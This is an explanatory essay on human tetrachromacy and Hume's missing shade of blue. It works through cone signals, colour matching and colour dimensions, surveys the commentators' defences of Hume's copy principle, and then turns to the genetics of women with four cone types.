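# Human tetrachromacy, Hume's missing shade of blue and imagining qualities never experienced

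## Colour dimensions and the ways a quality can be new

Human colour vision normally depends on three types of light receptor in the retina, called cones. Some women have a fourth type, and at least one woman appears to use it to tell apart colours that look identical to nearly everyone else. Colour vision that uses four types of cone is called tetrachromacy. It interests philosophers as well as vision scientists because it bears on the older question of whether a person can imagine a quality she has never experienced. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought a person could do this in at least one case, when a single shade of blue is missing from an otherwise complete set.

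Suppose a friend asks someone in that position to picture the missing shade of blue. She can think of the blue just darker and the blue just lighter, and she may well feel that she has the answer. The friend then asks her to picture a hue that only a tetrachromat sees, on a surface that looks plain yellow to her. She has no obvious place to start. The philosopher Fiona Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, reports that most people say they cannot visualise any colours beyond those they have already seen, and can only entertain the abstract thought that there might be some. Taken at face value, that report covers both the missing blue and the tetrachromat's hue. Yet the second request seems harder, and part of the difference lies in the number of independent ways in which colours can vary.

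### Cones and matching lights

The three ordinary cone types, S, M and L, are named for the short, middle and long wavelengths to which they are most sensitive, though their sensitivities overlap a great deal. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, describe cones as, in effect, photon counters. The wavelength of a photon (a particle of light) affects the chance that a cone absorbs it, but makes no difference after that. Colour scientists call this principle univariance. A single cone type is therefore colour-blind, because a change in its signal could come from a change in either wavelength or intensity.

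The table gives each cone's response to one unit of light at three wavelengths, in nanometres (nm). The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Cone (invented sensitivities) | 546 nm, green | 590 nm, yellow | 670 nm, red |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| L | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Added fourth cone | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

One unit of the green light and 1.8 units of the yellow light each give an M signal of 0.9, so the M cones alone cannot tell the two lights apart. The L signal differs, at 0.8 for the green light and 1.62 for the brighter yellow. Colour vision depends on comparing signals from different cone types in this way.

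If two physically different lights produce the same signal in every cone type a viewer has, they look the same to her, because no later stage of her visual system can recover the difference. Such lights are metamers for that viewer. In *Color Matching and Color Discrimination* (2003), Smith and Pokorny treat a colour match as a case where two lights of different composition produce identical neural signals.

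The three wavelengths in the table come from an experiment that the vision scientists Jordan and Mollon describe in *Tetrachromacy* (2019). Viewers tried to tell a mixture of 546 nm and 670 nm light from a pure 590 nm light. S cones are insensitive in this part of the spectrum, so an ordinary viewer can use only M and L signals. A match between a red–green mixture and a single-wavelength yellow or orange light is called a Rayleigh match.

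To find the match for the invented eye, let *g* be the amount of green light in the mixture and *r* the amount of red. The mixture has to produce the same M signal and the same L signal as one unit of yellow:

- M: 0.9*g* + 0.02*r* = 0.5
- L: 0.8*g* + 0.1*r* = 0.9

Adding the responses in this way relies on two of Grassmann's laws, which describe regularities in colour matching. A match still holds when both sides grow brighter by the same factor, and adding one matching pair of lights to another produces a further match. Multiplying the M equation by five gives 4.5*g* + 0.1*r* = 2.5, and subtracting the L equation leaves 3.7*g* = 1.6, so *g* is about 0.43 and *r* is about 5.54. The amount of red is large because both cones respond weakly at 670 nm. With these amounts the mixture and the yellow light are metamers, though they have no wavelength in common.

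The yellow light gives the fourth cone a signal of 0.75, but the mixture gives it only about 0.67 (0.39 from the green part and 0.28 from the red), so the match fails. Adjusting the amounts does not restore the match, because the viewer has only two amounts to adjust and three signals to match. About 1.68 further units of red would bring the fourth cone up to 0.75, but they would also raise the L signal from 0.9 to about 1.07 and change the M signal. Dimming the yellow light does not help either, because it lowers all three of its signals in proportion.

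A fourth cone does not always have this effect. If its response at each wavelength were exactly halfway between those of M and L (0.85, 0.7 and 0.06), the original mixture would give it a signal of 0.7, the same as the yellow light does, and the match would stand. An added cone provides new information only where its sensitivity is not a fixed blend of the sensitivities already present. Even then, the brain has to use the signal. Jordan and Mollon point out that a person with four cone types may still need only three adjustable lights to match any colour. Finding out whether the woman known as cDa29 needs a fourth requires an experiment, since counting her cone types would not settle it.

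### Channels, hues and spaces

An ordinary trichromat, a viewer with three independent cone signals, can match any light with a mixture of three suitably chosen others, though she sometimes has to add one of the three to the light she is matching. Three numbers are therefore enough to specify a light's effect on her cones. Smith and Pokorny show how to plot such matches in a three-dimensional space, and how to reduce that space to a plane by dividing out the overall amount of light. The plane represents the chromatic part of colour, roughly hue and vividness, and the dimension left out roughly corresponds to brightness.

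Brightness is one of the trichromat's three dimensions, and the other two are chromatic. A dichromat, with two independent cone signals, has brightness and one chromatic dimension. A tetrachromat who used all her signals would have brightness and three chromatic dimensions, so Jordan and Mollon can describe her equally well as having four independent signals or three independent ratios between them.

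The retina begins the comparison of cone signals. An opponent channel is a stage of processing that compares some cone signals with others. In *The Verriest Lecture*, Webster (2020) describes two early channels for colour, one comparing L with M and the other comparing S with L and M together. Physiological and behavioural evidence strongly supports these two channels.

Colour appearance does not match these channels neatly. Some hues look like mixtures. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple looks both reddish and bluish. An elementary hue does not look like a mixture of others. On the standard account, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering, there are four elementary hues: red, green, yellow and blue. They form two opposed pairs, so nothing looks both red and green or both blue and yellow. Matthen notes in *Unique Hues and Colour Experience* that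 most trichromats can learn to pick out these hues consistently with a little practice, although one person's pure green may be noticeably different from another's. "Mixture" here refers to how a hue looks, not to how lights combine. Red and green light together can make yellow, but a pure yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish.

The two early colour channels do not correspond to red–green and blue–yellow. According to Webster, the channel that compares S with L and M runs from purple to yellow-green, while the L-against-M channel runs from red to blue-green. Pure blue and pure yellow fall between the two. Researchers have looked for a later stage in the brain that might recombine the signals into Hering's pairs, so far without clear success. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, go further and reject the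 theory. Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, take a middle position, finding abundant behavioural evidence for Hering's theory but no hard-wired processes for it in the cortex. They scanned ten people who were rating how much redness, greenness, blueness or yellowness each of eight hues contained. In a colour-selective region of visual cortex, activity followed the similarity of the hues whatever the person was rating. Patterns resembling Hering's scheme appeared in frontal and parietal areas, where they depended on the task as well as the hue. This is a small study, known from a conference abstract, and it seems unwise to rely much on it, but it fits the suspicion that the elementary hues partly reflect how people judge colours and are not simply the output of dedicated channels.

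The dispute matters for the question of new colours. If the brain had one opponent channel for each pair of elementary hues, an additional channel might be expected to bring an additional pair, and we could count elementary hues by counting channels. Without that link, having a further dimension of colour vision would not settle whether a person saw a novel hue, meaning one that is neither a finer shade nor a mixture of familiar hues.

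A colour space is an arrangement of colours in which nearness stands for similarity. Arstila's *What makes unique hues unique?* distinguishes two ideas of this structure. In one, colours are made up of elementary hues; in the other, the structure consists only of which hues resemble which, and no hue has a special status. Matthen contrasts the Munsell system, which spaces colours by just noticeable differences, with the Swedish Natural Colour System, which starts from the elementary hues together with black and white. Colour spaces are idealisations. One attempt to make distance track noticeable differences produced a surface so folded that its maker, David MacAdam, estimated that the whole set of colours would need six dimensions. A trichromat still does not have six independent ways of seeing colours differ, just as a crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions but two numbers locate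 any point on it. The "number of dimensions" of someone's colour vision means the number of independent ways in which colours can differ for that person, and matching experiments are the most direct way to measure it.

### Five ways of being new

A quality that someone has never experienced may be related to the familiar ones in at least five ways.

| What is new | Relation to the familiar qualities | Example |
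|---|---|---|
| A missing value | Lies between known values on a known dimension | The unseen shade in Hume's row of blues |
| A value beyond the range | Continues a known series past its end | A shade further from orange than any red |
| An unfamiliar combination | Joins known elements that do not ordinarily occur together | A green that looks reddish |
| A new dimension | Differs from known colours in an additional independent way | The difference between the yellow light and its failed match, for a viewer who uses the fourth cone |
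| A new sense | Has no place in colour space | Whatever it is like for a bat, if it is like anything, to locate an insect by echoes |

These relations concern qualities, and a new physical stimulus need not bring a new quality. Macpherson mentions the speculation that a visual system sensitive to infrared light might see a shade beyond red. The infrared light would also have to produce a pattern of signals that no visible light produces, and the brain would have to treat that pattern as a continuation of the series. In the invented eye, 670 nm light produces M and L signals in a ratio of one to five. If an infrared light produced the same ratio, 670 nm light of some intensity would match it exactly.

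Conversely, a quality can be surprising even when only its position on a familiar dimension is new. Matthen points out that certain oranges and browns have the same hue and differ only in lightness, and that people find this very hard to see. Someone who had seen only bright oranges would be missing only the darker values, but she probably would not expect brown.

Reddish green shows that the border between a combination and a dimension is not sharp. In the standard space, every route from red to green passes through grey, yellow or blue. Macpherson suggests that a direct series of reddish greens could have a place, but that this would require adding a dimension to the space. The series would then put familiar elements in an unfamiliar arrangement.

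Ludwig Wittgenstein worried about how anyone could know that an unfamiliar property was a colour at all. Macpherson answers that some cases would be clear. A quality would count as a colour if it spread evenly over a surface in place of the familiar colours and resembled them in respects such as lightness or saturation (vividness). This seems right as far as it goes. It also implies that a new colour dimension always comes with familiar ones, whereas a new sense might share little or nothing with sight.

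Whether a colour is new also depends on whose experience sets the standard. Macpherson reserves the term "novel colours" for colours that people with normal trichromatic vision do not see in ordinary conditions, and regards a colour-blind person's first sight of red as exciting for that person but not especially interesting to philosophy. That is a reasonable choice for a theory of what colours exist, but the question about imagination concerns what one person can imagine given the experience she has had. For that question, red may be as good an example as any, with the advantage that other people already know what it looks like.

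### Imagining, describing and referring

In the George MacDonald fairy tale that Macpherson quotes, a boy looks at a rainbow and sees, before the red, a colour that is new to him. Readers understand the sentence easily, and Macpherson takes fiction of this kind as evidence that people can conceive of experiences of new colours. But understanding the sentence requires less than picturing the colour, and it helps to separate three achievements.

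The least demanding task is to refer to the quality. A speaker can use "the colour she sees there" to pick out a colour by way of a person and a place, without any idea what it looks like. David Chalmers gives an account of such indirect reference in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*. A person can think of the quality of red experience as the quality that typical red things typically cause in her, or she can attend to a present experience and think "this quality". The second way requires having the experience, but the first does not if she thinks of the quality caused in somebody else instead.

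Describing the quality takes more, because a description places it among other qualities. MacDonald does a little of this when he puts his colour before the red. The worked match does too, since it implies that a viewer with the fourth cone could see a difference between the yellow light and the mixture even though their M and L values are the same. In *Objective Phenomenology*, Lee defends the view that people can learn structural facts like these about an experience they have never had. If so, a trichromat could in principle learn the full layout of a tetrachromat's colour space, including which colours she finds similar and how many dimensions they vary along.

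That would still not settle what the colours look like. Macpherson observes that an entirely different set of qualities, standing in the same relations to one another, would fit the physiological facts equally well. Matthen's comparison of colour space with a map of the world offers a partial reply. Geographers could have run the zero line of longitude through Delhi instead of Greenwich, since nothing about either place singles it out, but red and yellow are distinctive because they look unmixed. A description that includes this character is more informative than one that lists only similarities, but a person who has never seen red could not learn from it how red differs from some other unmixed hue.

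Imagining the quality here means bringing to mind how it looks. Someone who had really pictured the missing blue, and not just described it correctly, should find on first seeing it that it looks the way she expected. Her confidence beforehand would not be enough to show that she had pictured it. A person can refer to a quality, and even describe it, without being able to imagine it. A trichromat can already refer to whatever the fourth cone adds to another woman's view of a yellow light, and with enough matching data she could describe where it lies, while having no picture of it at all. She has far more to work with when imagining the missing blue, because the description refers to shades she has seen, including a close neighbour on either side.

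## Hume's missing shade of blue

Hume described the missing shade as an exception to his own theory of how people come by their ideas. The case first appears in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He repeated it almost word for word nine years later in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, so he did not regard it as a slip. In both books he admitted the exception but left the theory unchanged. Commentators still disagree about whether he was entitled to do that. Their disagreement bears on how far imagination can go, because whatever lets a person imagine one unseen blue might also let them imagine many other things they have never experienced.

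### The copy principle and its exception

Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. An impression is a sensation or feeling a person is having, such as the red she sees in sunshine. An idea is the fainter image she forms when thinking or imagining, such as the red she pictures in the dark. Both can be simple or complex. The idea of an apple is complex because its colour, taste and smell can be told apart, but Hume holds that a single colour is simple because it has no parts to distinguish.

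The imagination has a good deal of freedom with complex ideas. Hume says he can picture a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, though he has never seen one. In the *Enquiry* he says the mind can compound, transpose, augment or diminish its materials. It cannot make new simple ideas. According to what commentators call the copy principle, every simple idea, when it first appears, comes from a corresponding simple impression, which it exactly represents.

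Hume's main evidence is that simple impressions and simple ideas come in matching pairs, and the impression always comes first. People give a child the idea of scarlet by showing her something scarlet, and nobody tries to produce the sensation by first exciting the idea. He adds that a person born blind has no idea of colours, a person born deaf has none of sounds, and nobody can form "a just idea of the taste of a pine-apple" without having tasted one. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that restoring a missing sense would bring the ideas with it. He also accepts that other beings may have senses that humans cannot conceive of, since only sensation could introduce the ideas.

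Straight after these examples, Hume asks his reader to suppose a man who has had his sight for thirty years and knows colours of all kinds, except for one shade of blue that he has never seen. Someone places all the other shades of blue before him, in order from the deepest to the lightest. According to Hume, the man will notice a blank where the shade is missing, because the colours on either side of it are further apart than any other neighbours in the row. Hume then asks whether the man can form the idea of the missing shade from his own imagination, and believes that few people will deny that he can. He takes this as proof that simple ideas do not always derive from the corresponding impressions, but he thinks the instance too singular to justify changing the general maxim.

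The case contradicts less of the principle than it may seem to. The man's idea does have a matching impression, in other people and perhaps in his own future, so Hume can still hold that simple ideas and impressions resemble each other. Nor does the idea arise without any experience, since the man relies on having seen the other blues. It helps to separate two claims:

- Copying: every simple idea derives from an earlier impression of the same quality.
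- Dependence: every simple idea derives in some way from earlier impressions.

The missing shade is a counterexample to copying but is compatible with dependence. Hume's use of the principle, however, requires copying. When he suspects that a philosophical term has no meaning, he asks which impression its idea comes from and treats the lack of an answer as confirming his suspicion. A defender of the term could reply that her idea arose in the same way as the idea of the missing shade.

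Hume does not explain why the pineapple should be different. One possible reason is that the man with the row of blues knows where the missing shade belongs, whereas even someone who has eaten many fruits has no row of flavours with a gap between two of them, and the blind man has no row of colours at all. If this is the explanation, a person can supply an unfamiliar quality only when he has an ordered series that includes its near neighbours. That would not settle how many qualities belong to such a series.

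### Defences of Hume

The simplest defence is Hume's own, that the exception is real but harmless. Dorsch (2015), in *Hume on the Imagination*, discusses a version that he attributes to Don Garrett, among others. On this version the copy principle is an empirical generalisation and can survive a few near misses. The missing blue is a near miss because the idea still depends on impressions of very similar blues. *Critique of first argument against the thesis*, an undated teaching page on the case, goes as far as suggesting that the example supports Hume: a man who had seen no other colours could not have formed the idea at all. (*Critique of first argument against the thesis* nevertheless concludes that Hume cannot settle for "almost all" simple ideas without ruining the test for empty terms.)

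Dorsch thinks the exception is more damaging to Hume than this. For Hume, ideas differ from impressions in being fainter and in being copies of them. But some ideas are vivid and some impressions are dim. If the man pictures the missing shade very vividly, his idea may be as lively as another person's impression of it. Neither is a copy, so Hume has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

Dorsch considers a repair that treats ideas as representations, like paintings. A painter can depict a drunkard without copying any particular one, and in the same way a person could imagine seeing a hue he had never seen. This accounts for the missing blue easily, perhaps too easily. The painter still needs to know what drunkards look like, and the comparison doesn't explain why Hume's man can imagine a blue he has never seen when nobody can imagine the taste of pineapple without having tasted it.

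Other defenders deny that the shade is a simple idea. John Locke, Hume's predecessor, had treated particular shades as modes of a single idea, blue, so that a person would not need to acquire each one separately. One could also argue that a blue must have parts because it resembles its neighbours in some respects and differs from them in others. Hume rejected this reasoning. In an appendix to the *Treatise*, he wrote that blue and green are different simple ideas but resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do. What makes them alike need not be separable from what makes them different. It is also hard to see what parts a light blue would have, since nobody can picture its blueness without any lightness.

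Hume used what he called a distinction of reason to handle aspects that the mind cannot separate. The colour and shape of a white marble globe are inseparable, but a person who compares it with a black globe and a white cube notices that it resembles them in different ways. The man might use similar comparisons to work out his missing shade, as a colour that resembles these blues in hue and that pale grey in lightness. This is a plausible account of how he could do it, but the exception remains because he still ends up with a simple idea and no earlier impression of that shade. Johnson (1984), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, makes this objection to a similar proposal, in which the man notes the precise degree of difference between neighbouring blues and then imagines the shade on the darker side of the gap becoming lighter by that degree. Johnson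 remarks that one exception is as good as a thousand when a principle is supposed to hold universally. Hume also set out distinctions of reason only a few sections after the missing shade, and did not go back to apply them.

Another suggestion is that simple ideas are units that Hume's theory postulates to explain thinking. If so, a reader who feels sure he could picture the missing blue has not thereby found a simple idea without an impression, because introspection could not establish that the idea was simple. But Hume does seem to think that readers can find simple ideas by introspection. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas* he invites them to test the principle on as many simple ideas as they please. He also challenges anyone who doubts it to produce a simple idea with no matching impression, which would be odd if nobody could identify simple ideas.

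Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, finds it incredible that Hume would state a universal principle, refute it on the next page, and do the same again nine years later. He also reports Robert Cummins's reading, in which having an idea of a colour is being able to recognise it. On this view, it would not be strange if a man who knows the other blues could recognise the missing one, and he might well do so. Nelson objects that the case would then contradict nothing, although Hume himself calls it a "contradictory phaenomenon".

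On Nelson's reading, Hume means to show only that an exception to his principle is conceivable. Hume wanted the principle to be an empirical one about human beings, so he had to show that it could have been false. By contrast, nobody can conceive of a married bachelor, because "all bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition. A thought experiment can show that an exception is conceivable but not that one exists, just as imagining that a struck billiard ball rises into the air does not show that any ball ever will. The text gives Nelson some support, since Hume introduces the case as proof that such ideas are "not absolutely impossible".

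Hume does not contradict himself on this reading, but it does not fit his example very well. If he had wanted a merely conceivable exception, he could have used a blind man who suddenly thinks of scarlet. Instead, he chose a case in which he expected nearly everyone to agree that a real person would succeed, and a paragraph later he still called it an exception.

Hume requires the man to have had thirty years' experience of colour, and Johnson asks what entitled him to do so. Another commentator, Max Thomas, had suggested that Hume included such requirements to limit the number of exceptions, but this doesn't explain why so much experience should be needed. Johnson proposes that Hume may have thought that colours have no order in themselves. Long experience would then build up a "habitual spectrum", a set of expectations about how colours are related, much as Hume thought repeated experience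 leads us to expect a dropped stone to fall. Only people with the right habits could supply a missing shade, which would limit the exceptions.

Johnson does not think the proposal works, because it implies that young children could not supply the shade, that people with very different experience of colours would order them differently, and that people would be less certain that nothing can be both sepia and puce all over than that nothing can be both red and blue all over. He disputes the second implication by citing research in which speakers of different languages named colours differently but arranged samples in the same way. His other objections rest mostly on common sense. He has no evidence about what children can imagine and places the burden of proof on the other side.

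Johnson concludes that a colour's relations to other colours are essential to it, and that people therefore acquire colour ideas in sets. This would explain how the man can imagine the missing shade, since the blues he knows would already determine where it belongs. But it would also undermine most of Hume's account, in which each simple idea comes separately from its own impression.

### How many shades could be missing

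None of these defences limits the exception to one shade. Hume needs some such limit, since he dismisses the case for being so singular. Johnson answers that all simple ideas belong to series of resembling instances, so a person could arrive at any of them from others in its series. That seems doubtful for tastes and smells, but even the blues alone allow far more than one exception.

Suppose the row runs in equal steps from blue 0, the deepest, to blue 64, the lightest. If only blue 31 is missing, the man has 30 and 32 to work from. If every odd-numbered blue is missing, he lacks thirty-two shades instead of one, but he still has both neighbours of each. If he could supply blue 31 before, he could presumably supply any one of them now. But because the gaps are all equal, he would notice no blank, and someone would have to tell him that any shades were missing. In Hume's example, the man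 can tell from the blank where a shade is missing, but he does not make the idea of the shade out of the blank.

He could imagine more missing shades if a shade he has imagined can serve as a neighbour for the next one. Blue 0 and blue 64 would then be enough to start from. He could imagine the shade halfway between them, blue 32, then blue 16 and blue 48, and after six rounds of halving he would have all 63 shades in between.

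The weakness of this procedure is its accuracy. If each halving can miss by up to half a step, the idea of a single missing shade is wrong by half a step at most. But errors carry over from round to round, and by the sixth they can add up to a little over two steps. He would still have an idea of some blue, but it might belong two places away in the row.

Ten adjacent missing shades are an intermediate case. If blues 30 to 39 are gone, the gap from 29 to 40 is eleven steps wide, and the person would need several rounds of finding the halfway shade to fill it. He would probably also judge the halfway point less well across a wider gap. Johnson describes a similar difficulty in music, though to make a different point. When he sight-reads on the trombone and the next note is a large, unfamiliar interval away, he cannot hear it inwardly until he has played it, even though notes form an orderly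 series and he has presumably heard that one many times before. People would probably get gradually worse at supplying shades as the gap widened, with no particular number of missing shades at which they had to stop. Such a gradual decline would not justify Hume in calling the case singular.

If the man is missing all the blues instead of one shade, what he can imagine depends on what counts as a blue. If he has still seen bluish colours such as turquoise and purple, he might try to picture a turquoise with the green taken out. If every bluish colour is gone, he has no such starting point, and for this hue he is in much the same position as the blind man. He will find a yellow or a grey halfway between a red and a green, and he can make any of these colours lighter or darker without getting closer to blue.

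Hume's list of mental powers implies a slightly different dividing line. As *Critique of first argument against the thesis* observes, making a deep blue lighter might count as diminishing it, which Hume allows, but finding a greenish blue between green and blue is neither diminishing nor compounding. Hume's own row of blues runs from deepest to lightest, so it is the easier kind of case. He certainly allowed that the mind can change the degree of a quality, since he thought people form the idea of God by taking the goodness and wisdom they find in their own minds and augmenting them without limit.

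Johnson extends the objection to qualities that no human being could sense, such as sounds that only bats and dogs hear and colours that only bees see. (He calls the bee colours infra-red, though bees detect ultraviolet.) If we could imagine those qualities, it would be pointless to test an idea by looking for its impression.

Sounds are a reasonable example, at least for a short distance, because a person who has heard a series of rising notes might well imagine one slightly higher than any she has heard. The colours are more doubtful, because Johnson assumes that what distinguishes bee colours continues a series that people already know. A colour might instead differ from the familiar ones along an additional dimension, and then nobody would arrive at it by continuing past violet. The exception therefore covers any series that a person knows, and perhaps a little beyond its ends, but Johnson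 gives no reason to think that it covers qualities outside all such series.

### Whether each shade has its own idea

Counting missing shades in this way assumes that every shade in the row has its own idea. Hume argues for this assumption just before he introduces the man. A colour can pass by small gradations into a very remote one. If no two neighbouring shades produced different ideas, he reasons, the two ends could not produce different ideas either. *Hume's Colors and Newton's Colored Lights*, a defence of Hume against the philosopher Eric Schliesser, explains that without this assumption a critic could reply that the man already had the idea from a neighbouring shade.

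If the ends of the scale produce different ideas, at least one pair of neighbouring shades must do so too, but Hume needs this to be true of every pair. Blues 0 to 40 could share one idea and blues 41 to 64 another, in which case a man who had seen every blue except 31 would lack no idea.

In a 2004 paper, Schliesser raises an objection from physics. Isaac Newton had used prisms to separate sunlight into rays that bend by different amounts and display different colours, with indefinitely many gradations between the main ones. Schliesser argues that neighbouring rays in this series look the same, so a colour can run imperceptibly into a remote one, which Hume had thought absurd. He concludes that Hume knew little of Newton's optics.

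*Hume's Colors and Newton's Colored Lights* replies that Hume was writing about impressions, not light. If nobody can tell two rays apart, they produce the same impression and therefore the same idea, so his argument is unaffected. Newton also never wrote that nearby rays look the same. He reported seeing as many degrees of colour as there were sorts of rays. The reply seems right about this, and Schliesser may also have misread Hume's sentence. Hume appears to accept that a colour can pass gradually into a remote one, and to find absurd only the further claim that no step makes a difference even though the ends differ. Schliesser's complaint about method is stronger. Newton thought that even minor exceptions to a rule deserved investigation because they might lead to a better rule, and Hume did not investigate the missing shade.

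A similar difficulty arises about how colours look, even if light is left out of the argument. In a finely graded row, each sample can look exactly like the next while the first and last look different. If two samples looked the same only when they produced the same response in the viewer, the first and last would have to look the same too. Papineau (2015) uses this puzzle in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* to question how many colour responses people have.

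The usual answer is well over a million, because people can detect about that many differences between samples placed side by side. Papineau objects that a person might see that two samples differ without first having a separate response to each. He suggests that colour vision involves two processes. One sorts each surface into a category, and he assumes about a hundred categories for illustration. The other compares adjacent surfaces and detects differences even when both belong to the same category. The puzzle about the row then disappears, because differences too small for the second process to detect can add up to one it can detect.

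Papineau also cites a 1955 study by Hamwi and Landis in which most observers could reliably tell apart only a few dozen colours when they saw the samples one after another. He also points to some patients with cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision through brain damage, who report that everything looks black, white and grey but easily find the boundary between surfaces that differ only in wavelength. Other patients have lost the ability to see form but still experience hues.

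This does not settle the number of responses. People may do badly with successive samples because they forget the first one, and Papineau accepts that this could explain part of the result. The evidence from the patients makes it more likely that there are two processes, but it does not show how finely the sorting process divides colours. Papineau calls his account a speculative simplification and expects the number of categories to vary from person to person, with painters perhaps having many hundreds.

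Papineau does not discuss Hume, but if he is even roughly right, the missing shade is a much weaker counterexample. Blue 31 would probably belong to the same category as blues 30 and 32, so the man would already have had the only response that blue 31 produces on its own. He would lack only some comparisons, which he could get from other people. In Papineau's example, a friend looks at two samples that the listener cannot see and reports that both are orange, and that the left one is redder, brighter, less yellow and less saturated. Papineau thinks the listener then has all the information she would get from looking.

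The man might not even notice the blank. On the simplest version of Papineau's account, the comparing process registers only that two neighbouring shades differ, not by how much. The step from blue 30 to blue 32 would then look just like the step from blue 28 to blue 29. Papineau leaves room for a version that also distinguishes larger differences from smaller ones, and Hume would need that version.

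A better counterexample would remove a whole category, such as navy blue or turquoise. The man would then lack a response, and any idea he formed would be new. But the colours on either side would be much further apart, so it is less obvious that nearly everyone would expect him to imagine the missing one. Hume's case is most convincing when the missing shade is very close to its neighbours, but that is also when there is most reason to doubt that an idea is missing.

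### Difficulties in testing the case

Hume reports no case of anyone supplying a shade they had never seen. He expects his readers to agree that it can be done, and this would be hard to test by experiment. Nelson points out that nobody can be sure of never having seen a particular blue. A person born blind who had just gained sight would be an exception, but she would hardly understand what the experimenter was asking for.

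It would also be hard to tell whether the man had succeeded in imagining the missing shade. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* considers asking him to mix paint to match it. By the time he gets it right, he is looking at the shade, so the correct mixture does not show that he had the idea beforehand. He could also have adjusted the paint until it was lighter than one neighbouring shade and darker than the other.

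An experimenter might do better to take the row away, show him single patches one at a time, and ask which of them belongs in the gap. People who had seen the complete row could do the same task for comparison. If the steps were very fine, both groups would do badly, as the results with successive samples that Papineau cites suggest, and the experimenter would learn nothing about imagination. Coarser steps would make the test fairer and the missing shade different enough from its neighbours to need an idea of its own.

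Even then, the man might choose correctly by reasoning that the patch should be a little lighter than one he remembers. That could be enough for Cummins, who holds that having the idea of a colour is just being able to recognise it. Anyone who requires the man to have pictured the shade in advance would have to rely on his report that it looked as he had expected.

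## The woman known as cDa29 and the evidence for a fourth colour dimension

A fourth colour dimension is easier to test for than the ability to imagine Hume's missing shade of blue, because nobody can check directly whether a person has pictured the right shade. Someone with a fourth dimension should be able to tell apart two lights that look the same to an ordinary viewer. In 2010, researchers reported that a woman they called cDa29 had done this without a mistake. In their 2019 review of the field, Jordan and Mollon still described her as the strongest candidate for tetrachromacy that anyone had identified.

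### How a woman can have four types of cone

A cone's photopigment, the molecule that absorbs light, determines which wavelengths the cone responds to best. Each photopigment contains a protein called an opsin, and the genes for the L and M opsins sit next to each other on the X chromosome. Their DNA sequences are 98% identical, according to Jameson, Bimler and Wasserman's *Re-assessing Perceptual Diagnostics for Observers with Diverse Retinal Photopigment Genotypes*. When egg cells form, a woman's two X chromosomes exchange segments, and genes this similar can misalign. The exchange may then produce a hybrid gene that is part L and part M. The pigment it makes usually has a peak sensitivity between those of the normal L and M pigments.

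A man has only one X chromosome. If a hybrid gene replaces one of his normal genes, he still has three cone types, but two of them are more alike than usual. This is anomalous trichromacy, a mild colour deficiency that affects about 6% of men. In deuteranomaly, the much more common form, a pigment closer to L replaces M, while in protanomaly a pigment closer to M replaces L.

The man's mother has two X chromosomes. Suppose one carries normal L and M genes, while the other carries a normal L gene and the hybrid gene that her son inherited. When she was an early embryo, each of her cells shut down one of its two X chromosomes at random, and that cell's descendants kept the same one shut down. Each cone makes its pigment from a single gene on the chromosome that remains active. Some of her cones therefore contain M pigment, some L, and some the hybrid pigment, written L′. With her S cones she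 has four types, which makes her a retinal tetrachromat. Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, estimate that about 12% of women carry anomalous trichromacy.

Her visual system also has to keep the fourth signal separate from the others. Evolution is unlikely to have provided a special pathway for a small minority of women, but the retina may not need one. In the centre of the retina, midget ganglion cells compare the signal from one cone with a mixture of signals from the cones around it. If the central cone is an L′ cone, the ganglion cell automatically compares L′ with the rest. The brain would then have to learn which of these ganglion cells belong together, perhaps by detecting which signals rise and fall together. The idea is not far-fetched, since some female monkeys, and some mice with an added human pigment,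 gain a colour dimension from an extra cone type.

Learning of this kind could still fail if the surroundings offer too little to learn from. Jordan and colleagues cite a 2007 modelling study in which Wachtler and colleagues found that natural scenes lack the information needed to learn a fourth cone signal without guidance. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (2024) reports a simulation with similar results. The simulated visual system learned from 900 images of natural scenes. In two further versions, it also learned from 100 patches of colour that only a tetrachromat could fully distinguish. With a human fourth cone, four-dimensional colour vision did not emerge from the natural scenes alone, and it emerged in only one of the two versions with added patches. With a pigeon's fourth cone, whose signal overlaps less with the others, it emerged in every version.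 A simulation cannot establish what happens in a woman's brain, but this one makes it plausible that two women with the same genes could develop different colour vision because they grew up looking at different things.

### From de Vries to the first candidates

The Dutch scientist H. L. de Vries first suggested in 1948 that such women exist. He thought that the daughters of anomalous trichromats must be tetrachromatic, since they inherit one X chromosome from their fathers. This was more than a decade before the discovery of X inactivation, which explains how the additional pigment gets its own cones.

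For a long time the evidence supported something less than a fourth colour dimension. In 1981, Nagy, MacLeod, Heyneman and Eisner reported on four women, all probable carriers, who could match colours with three lights like anyone else. Unusually, their matches stopped holding when the experimenters changed the colour of the background.

Suppose, for example, that a woman has both L and L′ cones, but the later stages of her visual system receive only the sum of their signals. One light produces an L signal of 10 and an L′ signal of 6, and another produces 8 and 8. Both totals are 16, so if her M and S signals also agree, she sees a match. If a coloured background then halves the response of her L cones but doesn't affect her L′ cones, the totals become 11 and 12, and the match fails. An ordinary trichromat's match survives such a change because both lights produce the same signal in each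 cone type, so a loss of sensitivity affects both equally.

Jordan and Mollon (1993), in *A Study of Women Heterozygous for Colour Deficiencies*, called this condition weak tetrachromacy. A weak tetrachromat has four types of cone but only three independent signals after the retina has combined them. A strong tetrachromat keeps four independent signals and needs four adjustable lights to match every colour. Both are retinal tetrachromats, but only the strong tetrachromat is a functional one. Jameson (2007), in *Tetrachromatic Color Vision*, uses "weak" for anyone with four working photopigments. Her "strong" also requires a demonstration with four independent lights, meaning that no mixture of three of them could replace the fourth. On either definition, a genetic test can show at most that a woman may be a weak tetrachromat, and behavioural evidence is needed to show that she is a strong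 one.

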